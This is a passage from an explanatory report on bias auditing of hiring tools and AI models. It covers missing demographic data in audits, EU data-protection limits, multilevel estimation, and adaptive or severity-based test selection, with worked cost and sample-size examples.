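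In 83 percent of the New York audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was recorded for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* people have no recorded group, the true selection rate of any one group lies between

selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

Suppose an employer selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the race of 50 others is unknown. The true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27 to 60 percent. In the real audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption about applicants with missing data. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 percent. The worst case can't hold for every group at once, so the 70 percent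 figure is a better measure of how little the audits rule out than of how much discrimination occurred.

European law makes some of these records hard to collect. The EU's general data protection rules treat data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories, which organizations may process only on specific legal grounds. Sex and age are not on that list, so an audit of older women faces fewer legal obstacles than one of Black women.

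The original text of the EU's AI Act (2024) adds a narrow exception for high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. To detect and correct bias, their providers may process special categories of personal data, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective. They must control access to the data, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

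These conditions protect people whose records could expose them to harm, but also make rare cells more expensive to study. Companies could collect records on 385 members of a small group sooner by pooling their data, as New York allows, but the ban on sharing makes this difficult. A provider that has deleted its records may have to collect new ones for the next audit.

### Borrowing information from other cells

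A *multilevel model* reduces the data needed for each cell by combining the cell's own rate with a prediction from the rest of the data. The estimate for a cell with *n* people is

*w* × (the cell's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the predicted rate)

The weight *w* grows with *n*. If true rates typically differ from the predictions by about 5 points, *w* is roughly *n* / (*n* + 100).

At the bank in the earlier example, female applicants over 60 had a predicted approval rate of 45 percent and a true rate of 30 percent. If the auditor has records of 25 of these women and 30 percent were approved, *w* is 0.2 and the estimate is 42 percent. With 900 women and the same approval rate, *w* is 0.9 and the estimate is 31.5 percent. The prediction in effect counts as another 100 applicants, so the estimate for a cell of 25 is as precise as one based on 125.

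A multilevel model adds the assumption that a rare cell differs from its prediction about as much as other cells do. At this bank the rare cell differs by more, and because its sample is small, the model estimates a 15-point gap as 3 points. Such a model can improve the estimates on average and still hide the one group that the bank treats exceptionally badly.

Molina and Loiseau describe a simpler method with a similar weakness. It adds a few imaginary decisions to every cell, such as one approval and one rejection. A cell with no real applicants then has an estimated approval rate of 50 percent, even if the bank would reject everyone in it. The estimates approach the true rates as data accumulate, but with many groups and few records they depend almost entirely on the imaginary decisions.

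Rahul and colleagues tested MAIHDA, a multilevel method common in public health research, on artificial questionnaire answers rounded to whole numbers. Their own method compares each cell with the sum of its separate effects and does not pull the estimates for small cells toward a prediction.

| | MAIHDA | Rahul and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a false flag when there was nothing to find | 97% | 20% |
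| Planted interactions found | 76% | 78% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 28% | 72% |

MAIHDA found almost as many interactions but raised many more false flags. The researchers tested it on only 30 datasets because it is slow. Their test concerns which cells to flag for interaction, so it doesn't show that multilevel models estimate rates poorly. On the language models' real answers, MAIHDA also flagged the three main combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation in at least 12 of the 13 models.

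### Looking harder where failures appear

A tester can also run a few tests on every combination, then run more on the worst ones. With six four-valued attributes, ten runs on each of the 4,096 full combinations come to 40,960, and another 385 on each of the 100 worst come to 38,500. The total of 79,460 runs costs about $1,590, compared with $31,539 for 385 runs on every combination.

This *adaptive search* relies on a bad combination failing at least once in the small first sample. A combination that fails 30 percent of the time has a 3 percent chance of passing all ten runs, but one that fails 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance. If it passes, the tester may never return to it.

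The second stage needs fresh runs, because many of the worst results in the first stage are due to chance. If every combination had the same 5 percent failure rate, about 47 of the 4,096 would still fail at least three of their ten runs. Using fresh runs also means the tester has to correct for 100 tests instead of 4,096.

Adaptive search saves little or nothing when testing pairs. A first stage with 50 runs per pair takes 800 runs in a balanced design. Follow-up runs for one pair provide little data on the others, so once the tester follows up 14 pairs, the total exceeds the 6,160 runs that would have measured all 240. Adaptive search is more useful for large combinations and when each run is expensive.

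Targeted tests can also cover cells that a general audit leaves out. Rahul and colleagues used one to find an interaction between caste and class that their main audit had too little data to detect. But they had to suspect the interaction first, and they tested one contrast rather than all 47 pairs that the audit had skipped.

Results from other models can also guide the search. In Wan and Wang's experiments with altered photographs and questions, starting with the changes that had most often broken other models worked better than random choice or covering arrays. This approach depends on models sharing weaknesses, so it may work less well on a new kind of model.

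### Choosing combinations by severity

Testing every combination with equal precision wastes money when some failures do much more harm than others. A tester could choose the 20 combinations where a failure would be most dangerous and run each 30,000 times. If no run fails, the tester can conclude that each combination's failure rate is below about 0.01 percent. This costs about $12,000, while the same precision for all 4,096 combinations would cost about $2.5 million. The monitor for self-updating agents made a comparable saving by checking only linked groups of updates.

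Testing only the most important combinations assumes that someone can tell in advance which ones they are. A test plan limited to weapons questions in major languages will not reveal that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to teenagers who write in Hindi. Testing a small random sample of the remaining combinations would give the tester some chance of noticing such a failure.

The choice can also reflect who had influence over it. Local Law 144 covers race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy, so an employer can publish every ratio the law requires without checking how its tool treats women over 60. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues, who attribute this narrow focus partly to industry lobbying.
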